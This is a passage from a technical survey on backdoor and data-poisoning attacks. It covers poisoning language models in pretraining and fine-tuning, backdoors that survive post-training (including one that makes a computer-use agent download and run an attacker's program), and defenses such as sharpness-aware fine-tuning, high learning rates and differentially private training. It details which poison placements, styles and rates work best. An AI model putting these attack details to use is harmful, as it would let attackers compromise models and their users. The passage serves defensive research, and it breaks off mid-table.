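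An engineer could in principle use the density effect as a defense by putting documents from the same source in the same batches. If an attacker controlled one website, the same number of poisoned documents would then be spread over fewer training steps. But the effect appeared in batches where at least a tenth of the examples were poisoned, and Souly and colleagues expect it to be negligible in realistic attacks. Grouping similar documents could also make ordinary training less stable.

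### Early, late or spread out

The amount of clean pretraining before the poison arrives seems to have little effect on how easily a model learns the backdoor. The three Pythia checkpoints described earlier learned it about equally fast at the same learning rate, although the latest had trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest. The poison in these runs was concentrated, however, which could have hidden a small effect.

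An early backdoor also has to survive the rest of pretraining. Souly and colleagues poisoned the latest checkpoint with five batches, then finished its pretraining on about 1,000 clean batches. Attack success fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by a similar amount. Most of the decline therefore comes early, and a backdoor that survives the first stretch of clean training may last a long time.

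Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to notice. Right after the poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes switched to German when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. These false activations quickly became rare during further clean training, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. An attacker might therefore prefer to place the poison early in pretraining, even though the backdoor would lose some strength.

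Position mattered more in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the poisoned examples at the beginning, at the end or spread evenly through the data. At a constant learning rate, the results were:

- **Spread evenly:** This arrangement worked best.
- **At the beginning:** The attack mostly failed because later clean training weakened the backdoor. After about 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how much poison the model had seen.
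- **At the end:** The attack worked well with about 100 or more poisoned examples but failed with fewer.

Spreading poisoned examples across more batches gives the model more training steps that include them, which helps explain why spreading works best. Each poisoned example came with a matching refusal, so 20 poisoned examples at one end of the data formed a block of 40. With a batch size of 32, the model took only one or two steps on that block. Spread through 10,000 examples, the same 20 would fall into almost 20 different batches. A block with 100 poisoned examples takes six or seven steps, which was apparently enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

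It is harder to explain why twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when placed at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. If order didn't affect learning, poisoning at the end should work better, because no clean training follows to weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning must make the backdoor harder to learn, without completely removing one that the model has already learned. As evidence, they report that when the poisoned examples came at the end, attacks needed fewer of them in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. They call this effect path dependence, meaning that the same examples can produce different models depending on their order, but they have no good explanation for why ordinary fine-tuning would cause it.

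Late poison may also have too little time to take full effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tracked a language model's loss on individual batches during pretraining. The loss dropped after the model trained on a batch but reached its lowest point about 25 steps later. They suspect the delay came from momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps. If the fine-tuning of Llama used a similar optimizer, poison at the very end would lose much of this delayed effect.

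Momentum probably isn't the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for why 10,000 examples gave more protection than 1,000. A simple test would be to train for a few dozen more steps on clean data after the late poison. If attack success rose, momentum's delayed effect would be at least partly responsible.

These results suggest that an engineer who has to use untrusted data should put it early in fine-tuning and finish with a long stretch of trusted data. The usual practice of shuffling everything together is the best arrangement for the attacker. The order of the batches is also worth protecting, since *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that an attacker who controls it can plant a backdoor using only clean data.

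### From pretraining to a finished assistant

After pretraining, developers usually put a language model through several more stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to favor the better of two answers. Some models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A backdoor learned in pretraining has to survive all of these stages, usually without the trigger appearing again.

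In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data at random positions. They tested three backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private information) or answer harmful requests. They also tested a trigger-free attack that changed the model's factual claims and product preferences.

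In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every attack except the one involving harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts and clearly persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. That is about twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

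The backdoor for harmful requests may have failed because safety training teaches the model to refuse such requests, although ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model to write sensible answers and didn't remove the gibberish backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the more complicated behavior of complying with harmful requests. When they added the trigger to a harmful request, the models often produced incoherent text, so poisoning during pretraining had affected the models, but not in the way the attacker wanted.

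Souly and colleagues found that post-training also weakened the language-switching backdoor. They treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behavior and trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%. In Pythia, which had learned it in pretraining, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. General instruction training beforehand made little difference. This post-training directly opposed the backdoor's behavior, so it was probably more effective than training on unrelated tasks would have been.

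Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated part of Zhang and colleagues' work while pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data with the backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt and 0.01% with the one that makes it output gibberish, using a different trigger for each. The model learned both, confirming that these backdoors can be learned in pretraining. They tested it before any post-training, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoors persist afterward. The same run included nine other experiments, but these changed only a small part of the data and appeared to interfere little with one another.

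Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of persistence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. Post-training included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

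They tested two triggers. One was a string of unusual symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary user request. They also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some showed a conversation in which the assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update.

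The table shows the results after all post-training for documents that stated the rule in prose. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request.

| Model size | File-path trigger: attack success | Unusual-symbols trigger: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
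| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these figures much higher than an ordinary attack success rate. If every request were equally likely to activate the backdoor, 92.7% success over 32 attempts would take only about an 8% chance per attempt. Even an 8% chance is dangerous in a widely used agent, because one successful attempt can give the attacker control of a computer.

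Post-training barely weakened the strongest backdoor. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low right after pretraining, probably because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active when later training teaches the model to act as an agent.

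The style of the poison also mattered. When the poisoned documents showed example conversations, the largest model's final attack success was only 3.2% for the file-path trigger and zero for the unusual symbols. Hu and colleagues suggest that later conversations can overwrite a learned response pattern but leave a general rule in place, because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. This could help explain why the same number of poisoned tokens produces a lasting backdoor in one experiment but not in another.

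The poison had little effect on ordinary performance. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On clean command-line tasks, the finished agents never issued the harmful command. A developer who ran only ordinary tests would therefore have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Attack success rose with model size even though every model trained on the same number of poisoned documents. This fits the idea that larger models learn rare patterns more easily. But the smallest model trained on far more text relative to its size, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

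Hu and colleagues greatly lowered the poisoning rate for the largest model, using the unusual symbols and the prose documents. This left only a weak backdoor.

| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of poisoned documents | Attack success after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row is a single run, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. The 20.0% in the first row is also higher than the 10.5% average over three runs in the previous table. In these runs, 2,500 poisoned documents had very little effect, although 250 were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The harmful command is a more specific behavior, and it also had to survive post-training. The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining therefore can't be used as a general estimate of how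 many an attacker needs to compromise a finished agent.

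## Are triggers easier to learn or remove when the solution is flat?

Fine-tuning on clean data removes most backdoors from image classifiers if the optimizer is designed to find flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. But when the training data contains poisoned examples, the same kind of optimizer seems to make a network respond more strongly to the trigger. High learning rates move a network out of sharp solutions and remove many backdoors, though they can lower accuracy on clean data. The sharpness of a backdoored network is a poor predictor of whether its backdoor will survive fine-tuning.

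### Sharpness and the learning rate

A solution is sharp if the loss rises quickly when the weights move away from it. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives introduced earlier. This number, written λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature a raises the loss by about

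½ad²

Suppose a network classifies an image of a frog with the trigger patch as a bird with almost 100% confidence, so its loss on the attacker's label is close to zero. Fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance of 0.5. If the curvature in that direction is 2, the loss rises to 0.25 and confidence in "bird" falls to 78%. If the curvature is 20, the loss rises to 2.5 and confidence falls to 8%. We might therefore expect sharp backdoors to be easier to remove.

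Curvature also limits the learning rate. If the loss is ½aw², its gradient is aw, and a step of plain gradient descent gives

w_new = (1 − ηa)w

The weight w approaches the minimum only if the learning rate η is less than 2/a, where a is the curvature. With a curvature of 20, the limit is 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so the weight overshoots but settles. At 0.11, each step multiplies it by −1.2, and after ten steps it is about six times as far from the minimum as it started. At that rate, training can settle only where the loss is flatter. In real networks the limit is less exact, because curvature varies from place to place, batches add noise and momentum changes the threshold.

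Clean fine-tuning updates the weights using only the loss on clean images. The curvature of this loss therefore affects how the weights move, while the curvature of the loss on poisoned images affects how much that movement weakens the backdoor.

### Sharpness of backdoored networks

*BackdoorBench* measures the flatness of the loss separately on clean and poisoned images, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and a version of ResNet-18 trained with 10% poison. Most of the backdoored networks were at fairly flat points of the clean loss, but results on poisoned images depended on the attack. For three triggers that are the same in every image, the poisoned loss was even flatter than the clean loss. Triggers that vary from image to image could produce a very sharp poisoned loss. The poisoned loss was also very sharp for the BadNets patch, although that patch is the same in every image. *BackdoorBench*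 suggests that the patch strongly activates one path through the network, so small weight changes along that path have large effects.

WaNet, which warps the image slightly, also made the clean loss sharp, with a λmax of 176.2. By the rule above, plain gradient descent would be unstable there at any learning rate above about 0.011.

Four defenses generally made the loss sharper, especially Anti-Backdoor Learning and a pruning method. *BackdoorBench* warns that measuring sharpness on poisoned images makes no sense for a defended network. Such a network is no longer at a minimum of the loss on those images, so the loss has a slope there, and curvature alone doesn't describe how it changes. The measurements on clean images avoid this problem and suggest that a network can lose its backdoor without reaching a flatter solution.

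Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, compared backdoored networks with an unpoisoned one and found the backdoored ones sharper. After about 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the difference was clear for all four attacks they tracked. They argue that a network ends up in a sharper solution when it has to fit two different kinds of data, as *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) had conjectured. They also give a proof, but it compares upper limits on curvature, and a higher limit does not guarantee higher actual curvature.

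Comparing sharpness between networks can also mislead, since a network can seem sharper simply because its weights are smaller. Halving the weights that feed into a normalization layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes the curvature with respect to those weights four times as large.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that engineers use to improve accuracy on new data. It chooses the weights w by solving

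min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

where L is the loss and ρ limits the size of the weight change ε. The formula resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change is to the weights instead of the image. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and uses that gradient for the update. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

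SAM favors flat solutions because it minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. For example, if two valleys both have a lowest loss of zero but have curvatures of 20 and 2, and ρ is 0.1, the worst loss within ρ of the bottom is 0.1 in the sharp valley and 0.01 in the flat one.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used SAM to remove backdoors. Plain fine-tuning often fails because a backdoored network already fits clean images well, so its gradients on them are tiny and its weights hardly move. After they fine-tuned a network on 5% of the clean training data for 100 epochs, a trigger blended into the whole image still worked 82% of the time, down from 98%.

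*BackdoorBench* describes a related pattern for a clean-label attack. A network trained with 5% poison was 99% accurate on the images later used for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed its response to the trigger. A network trained with 10% poison was only 92% accurate on those images, so fine-tuning had more to correct, and it weakened the backdoor much more. Using more poison may therefore make a backdoor easier to remove.

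SAM avoids tiny gradients by computing them at nearby weights with higher loss, where they are larger. Zhu and colleagues also made the perturbation ε bigger for larger weights, since the neurons that responded most to triggers tended to have large weights. For the same gradient, ε moves a weight twice as large four times as far.

They fine-tuned on 5% of the clean training data with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet.

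| | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: attack success | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet: attack success | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

The gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from fine-tuning repairing the damage from two attacks, which had reduced it to about 84.5%. Across the other eight attacks, SAM lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. With only 1% of the clean data, or 500 images, every attack's success rate still fell below 5%, and clean accuracy averaged 90.4%.

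Karim and colleagues found a larger loss of clean accuracy when they tested the same defense against 14 attacks on CIFAR-10. On average, it lowered attack success by 94.3 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.5. They were comparing it with their own method, so their settings may not have suited it. The defense also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on a network with no backdoor, so using it as a precaution can reduce accuracy even when there is nothing to remove.

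Their own method adds two penalties to the fine-tuning loss. One penalizes the approximate sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the other discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. The method lowered attack success by 95.9 points and clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

### Does flatness explain the removal?

If sharpness determined how easily fine-tuning removes a backdoor, the sharpness measurements in *BackdoorBench* should predict Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning results. Both studies used the same type of network, dataset, poisoning rate and default attack settings. The table compares their results for seven attacks. The networks were probably not identical, so only large patterns are meaningful.

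| Trigger | Loss on poisoned images | Attack success before | After plain fine-tuning | After SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint low-frequency pattern | Flat | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Stripes | Flat | 97.9% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Patch optimized for the network | Flat | 100% | 35.5% | 4.1% |
| BadNets patch | Sharp | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Different visible pattern in each image | Sharp | 98.4% | 65.9% | 1.1% |
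| Different hidden pattern in each image | Sharp | 97.1% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | Sharp | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

There is no clear pattern. In both the flat and the sharp group, plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated some backdoors and left others almost intact. This may be because λmax measures curvature only in the sharpest direction, and clean fine-tuning may move the weights in other directions.

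SAM worked against all seven attacks, but flatness may not be the reason. Zhu and colleagues' version also keeps the updates from becoming tiny and shrinks large weights, and either effect alone could weaken a backdoor. A comparison with plain fine-tuning that moved the weights equally far would help separate these explanations.

### Sharpness-aware training on poisoned data

An engineer might also use SAM for the original training run, without knowing that some of the data is poisoned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found that this made the backdoor more prominent inside the network. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to a clean image. In the neurons most sensitive to the trigger, the change was larger with SAM than with ordinary training,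 while in the others it could be smaller.

The weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons also grew, but they shrank when Zhu and colleagues used SAM for clean fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. When the training set includes poisoned images, fitting them lowers the loss, so SAM looks for a solution in which the backdoor also withstands small weight changes. With clean data, keeping the backdoor does not lower the loss.

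Zhang and colleagues turned this into a way to find poisoned images. They trained a network with SAM, rescaled its internal features and passed them to existing detection methods. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by a blended trigger, one of these methods, which groups images by their features, found 2.3% of the poisoned images after ordinary training and 98.8% with the new procedure. It also wrongly flagged 11.9% of the clean images, or about 5,650, compared with 7.7% after ordinary training. The feature rescaling accounts for part of the improvement, but SAM alone helped considerably in tests with two other detection methods.

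Zhang and colleagues measured neuron responses and detection rates, but they did not compare attack success with and without SAM as the number of poisoned images changed. Their experiment therefore doesn't directly show that SAM makes triggers easier to learn. SAM might make a network respond more strongly to a trigger it has learned without reducing the number of examples it needs to learn it. The results still give engineers reason not to rely on SAM to make networks resist backdoors as a side effect. Attackers who control training can also seek flat solutions so that their backdoors survive fine-tuning, as Pham, Ta and colleagues showed in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024).

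### Removing backdoors with a high learning rate

Raising the learning rate is a simpler way to move the weights farther. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, two older BERT backdoors fell below 50% success at a rate of 7×10⁻⁵, just above the usual range of 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴ they were nearly gone, working on 12% and 18% of movie reviews, while an unpoisoned model made the same mistake on 8.9%. The paper's own attack, which plants the backdoor in the early layers that fine-tuning changes least, still worked 56.5% of the time. Above 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned its task properly, so higher rates were not a practical defense.

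Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tried to combine the benefits of high and low learning rates in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They found that a rate of 0.1 could remove a backdoor from an image classifier within one epoch but reduced clean accuracy, while low rates preserved accuracy but left the backdoor in place. Their "super-fine-tuning" repeatedly raises the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. After about ten epochs, the peak drops to 0.001 so that the network can recover its accuracy.

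On CIFAR-10, this cut a blended trigger's success rate from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy of about 94%. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the same trigger still succeeded 97.8% of the time. The method also worked against the low-frequency pattern, whose poisoned loss is flat according to *BackdoorBench*, so escaping sharp minima can't fully explain the effect. Large steps also move the weights farther, and enough movement can break a backdoor even when its loss is flat.

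For these results, Sha and colleagues normally used a complete clean copy of the training set. A defender with that much trusted data could train a new network from scratch, though this would take more computation. The method still worked in most cases with 20% of the clean data, but with 10%, the blended trigger kept a success rate of 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed nearly all the backdoors even with 10% of the data, but clean accuracy for the blended attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

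*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) gives some theoretical support for starting with a high learning rate. It proves that a high initial rate speeds up backdoor removal when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. In that case, clean fine-tuning always leads to the same clean solution, and the rate affects only how quickly. A deep network, by contrast, can have many solutions that fit the clean data, including some that keep the backdoor.

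A high rate can also appear to remove a backdoor when it has damaged the whole model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests this with world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. An attacker poisons the world model so that a controller trained with it fails when the trigger appears. The paper fine-tunes a poisoned and an unpoisoned world model on clean data, then trains a new controller with each. The table shows the controllers' scores (higher is better).

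| Clean data and learning rate | Poisoned model: no trigger | Poisoned model: trigger | Unpoisoned model: no trigger | Unpoisoned model: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| Full data, 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| Full data, 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |
| Less data, 0.003 | 52 | 59 | 51 | 43 |

At the highest rate, the trigger no longer affected the score. But the same fine-tuning reduced the unpoisoned model's score from probably above 950 to 156, and with less data neither model was useful. A defender who measured only the gap between triggered and ordinary scores would count the last row as a success.

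A network may retain traces of a backdoor even after a successful removal. After Sha and colleagues removed a patch backdoor, retraining the network on poisoned data restored the backdoor to 93.5% success within two epochs. A network that had never been poisoned took seven epochs to reach a similar level. Sha and colleagues also found that backdoors were easy to restore after the other defenses they tested.

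Language models may keep similar traces of removed backdoors. Huang and colleagues treated backdoored agents by installing a second, known backdoor and then training the agents to ignore it. In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the later training removed almost all the rest. But the internal layers of one treated agent still showed signs that it recognized the original trigger. Every removal used the same learning rate and schedule, so it is unknown whether a higher rate would also erase these traces.

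## Does differentially private training keep a trigger from being learned?

Differentially private training limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. In a 2023 test on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images in the training set, it stopped a patch trigger almost completely, and the best versions lowered clean accuracy by two or three percentage points. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result and often covers only a handful of poisoned examples. Much of the practical protection seems to come from limiting the influence of individual examples or outvoting them, which a training method can do without being private.

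### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of a training method, and its original purpose is to stop a model from revealing whose data it learned from. Suppose D and D′ are training sets that differ in one example. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A smaller ε, or privacy budget, means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one example can raise the probability of any outcome by about 11%, while at ε = 1 it can nearly triple it. δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

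We can apply the definition to a backdoor attack by letting S be the set of models that label a certain patched frog "bird". The inequality then limits how much one poisoned example can raise the chance of that mistake.

### DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each example in the batch.
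2. Clip it to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Gradients shorter than C stay the same.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC in every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights with the result, as in ordinary training.

If k of the examples in a batch are poisoned, their clipped gradients add at most kC to the sum, so they move the average gradient by at most

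kC / B

If they replaced clean examples, the average can shift by up to twice as much, because the clean examples' contributions also disappear.

Over a training run, a poisoned image's effect can grow in proportion to the number of times it is used, while the noise partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and a noise multiplier of 3, one poisoned image appears in about ten of the roughly 3,900 batches, so it contributes at most 10C/B in total, where C is the clipping norm and B is the batch size. The accumulated noise in any given direction has a standard deviation of about 62.5 × 3 ≈ 188 times C/B. To match that, the attacker would need about 19 poisoned images whose gradients all reach the clipping norm and point in the same direction.

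### What the guarantee says about poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what the definition implies for an attacker who changes k examples. Each changed example can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε, so k of them can multiply it by e^(kε). Applied to attack success, their argument gives

attack success ≤ e^(kε) · base rate + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

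The base rate is how often a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label to triggered images. The table uses ε = 1 and a base rate of 1%, and leaves out the δ term.

| Poisoned examples | Highest attack success the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | No limit (the formula gives 148%) |

When δ is 0.00001, the last term adds only about 0.01 percentage points for three poisoned examples. With five poisoned examples, the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

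The number of poisoned examples the guarantee can cover is inversely proportional to the privacy budget ε. The limit on attack success reaches 20% with three poisoned examples at ε = 1 and with 30 at ε = 0.1. To keep that limit below 20% against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining, ε would have to be about 0.012 per document. At ε = 8, the guarantee places no limit on attack success even with a single poisoned example.

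### Why measured resistance can exceed the guarantee

The guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset and attack, including attacks that nobody knows how to carry out. It also relies only on the privacy property, not on anything else about how the model learns. A real backdoor attack has to teach the model a rule that works on new images, and the gradients of the examples it uses rarely all point in the most damaging direction.

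Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of logistic and ridge regression, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished weights. They used no triggers and tried to change the model's weights or its predictions on chosen inputs. On 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points had little effect, but the attacks became steadily more effective as they changed more points, up to 100. On a wine-quality dataset with ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 examples substantially raised a poor wine's predicted quality. Even their best attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit, and they note that the limit may be too loose, or their attacks too weak.

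The same reasoning can be used to infer a lower bound on ε from the measured effect of poisoning. If ten poisoned examples raise the probability of some outcome from 1% to 90%, then ε must be at least ln(90)/10, or 0.45 (ignoring δ). Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used poisoning attacks this way in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) to investigate whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its guarantee implies.

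### Clipping or noise?

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately. They studied DP-SGD as a way to control gradients and did not require a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones. In one experiment, researchers retrained a network that already recognized clothing, after adding images with a white square in the corner and the label "coat" until they made up 1% of the data. The gradients from these images were much larger than the clean ones at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the patch. Clipping large gradients should therefore slow the learning of a trigger most at the beginning, when the network still gets the poisoned images wrong.

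Their tests of the defense used other kinds of poisoning, without triggers. In the simplest, an attacker adds one altered example to the retraining data to make the model misclassify one chosen test example. Clipping alone worked fairly well:

| Data and model | Attack success without clipping | With clipping | Relative loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% | Under 10% |
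| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 50.0% | 21.0% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10, a setting with noise gave about the same protection and lowered clean accuracy by only 15%. On clothing images, clipping alone cut attack success to 1.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 4%. Adding noise cut attack success to zero.

Clipping was much less effective when the attacker could add several poisoned examples. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisoned examples it needed rose from about 1.1 to 5.4. This fits the kC/B limit, since an attacker can offset a smaller C with a larger k. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to 7.1% in logistic regression and zero in a small neural network, but it also removed 75% and 61% of their clean accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of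 noise throughout training, even though the gradients shrink as the model learns.

Backdoor attacks normally use many poisoned examples, so these results suggest that clipping alone would increase the number an attacker needs but not prevent the attack. *BackdoorBench* found that poisoned gradients point in unusually similar directions early in training. Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, so these gradients would still add up after being clipped.

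The limit on gradient size has to apply to each example separately. In one comparison, Borgnia and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead, because their network's normalization layers made per-example clipping impractical. Clipping the whole batch still allows one poisoned example to dominate the direction of its gradient, so their weak results for "DP-SGD" are little evidence of how well DP-SGD works with per-example clipping.

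### Is privacy the cause?

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that private training resists poisoning because it benefits from robust learning algorithms, not because differential privacy is itself a defense.

An experiment by Hong and colleagues supports this. They trained a model privately on clean data, then retrained it without privacy protection on data containing one poisoned example. The attack succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% when neither stage was private and 17.8% when only the retraining was private. The privacy guarantee from the first stage doesn't cover poison added in the second, so something else about the privately trained model must have made it harder to attack.

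DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the clipping limit C, so changing C leaves ε the same. Varying C can therefore help separate the effect of privacy from that of clipping. If attack success depended mainly on the privacy guarantee, it should not change much with C.

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) held the noise multiplier at 5.6 and found that how well a patch trigger worked depended on the clipping limit C, the optimizer and the learning rate. Attack success followed a different pattern when a low learning rate was combined with heavy noise and a tight clipping limit. They suspect that the network could barely learn ordinary images in that setting but still learned the trigger, which looks the same every time. If so, private training with poorly chosen settings can suppress useful features more than the backdoor.

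### DP-SGD, PATE and label-only privacy

Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD with three other private methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final layers. The attacker added a 4×4 patch to half the images of one class and relabeled them as another. On CIFAR-10, this affected 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on MNIST, with clean accuracy of 91.2% and 98.9%, respectively.

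PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) splits the private data among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on labels for a separate set of unlabeled public images, and a "student" model learns from those images and the winning labels. PATE adds noise to the votes to protect privacy and can discard any image on which too few teachers agree.

With 200 teachers and 40,000 private images, each teacher trains on only 200 images, of which about ten carry the patch. Only some teachers learn the trigger from these, so the teachers' labels for patched images differ. The agreement threshold removes many of those images before the student trains on them. Razmi and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowered attack success with very little loss of accuracy.

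PATE did best without noise, when it offered no differential privacy. It beat every other method against the 2,500-image attack. Adding noise to the vote result also lowered attack success, but it reduced accuracy substantially, and even a high noise level left ε at 4 because the student used 10,000 labels. This is strong evidence for Oprea and Jagielski's view, since voting protected the student without any privacy guarantee.

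The other two methods protect only the labels. LP-2ST builds on randomized response, which keeps a label with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one. With ten classes and ε = 1, basic randomized response keeps the given label only 23% of the time and picks each of the others 8.5% of the time, which is far more label noise than an engineer would normally add. LP-2ST trains in two stages. In the second, it limits the random choice to classes to which the first-stage model assigns high probability, which may exclude "bird" for a patched frog. ALIBI instead writes each label as a list of numbers, with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. It adds random noise to these numbers and uses Bayesian inference to estimate the original label as training proceeds.

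LP-2ST with ε = 1 reduced the success of the 2,500-image attack to 39%, with clean accuracy of 78%. For a weaker attack with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set), Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest privacy budget that kept attack success at or below 1%.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Privacy budget ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
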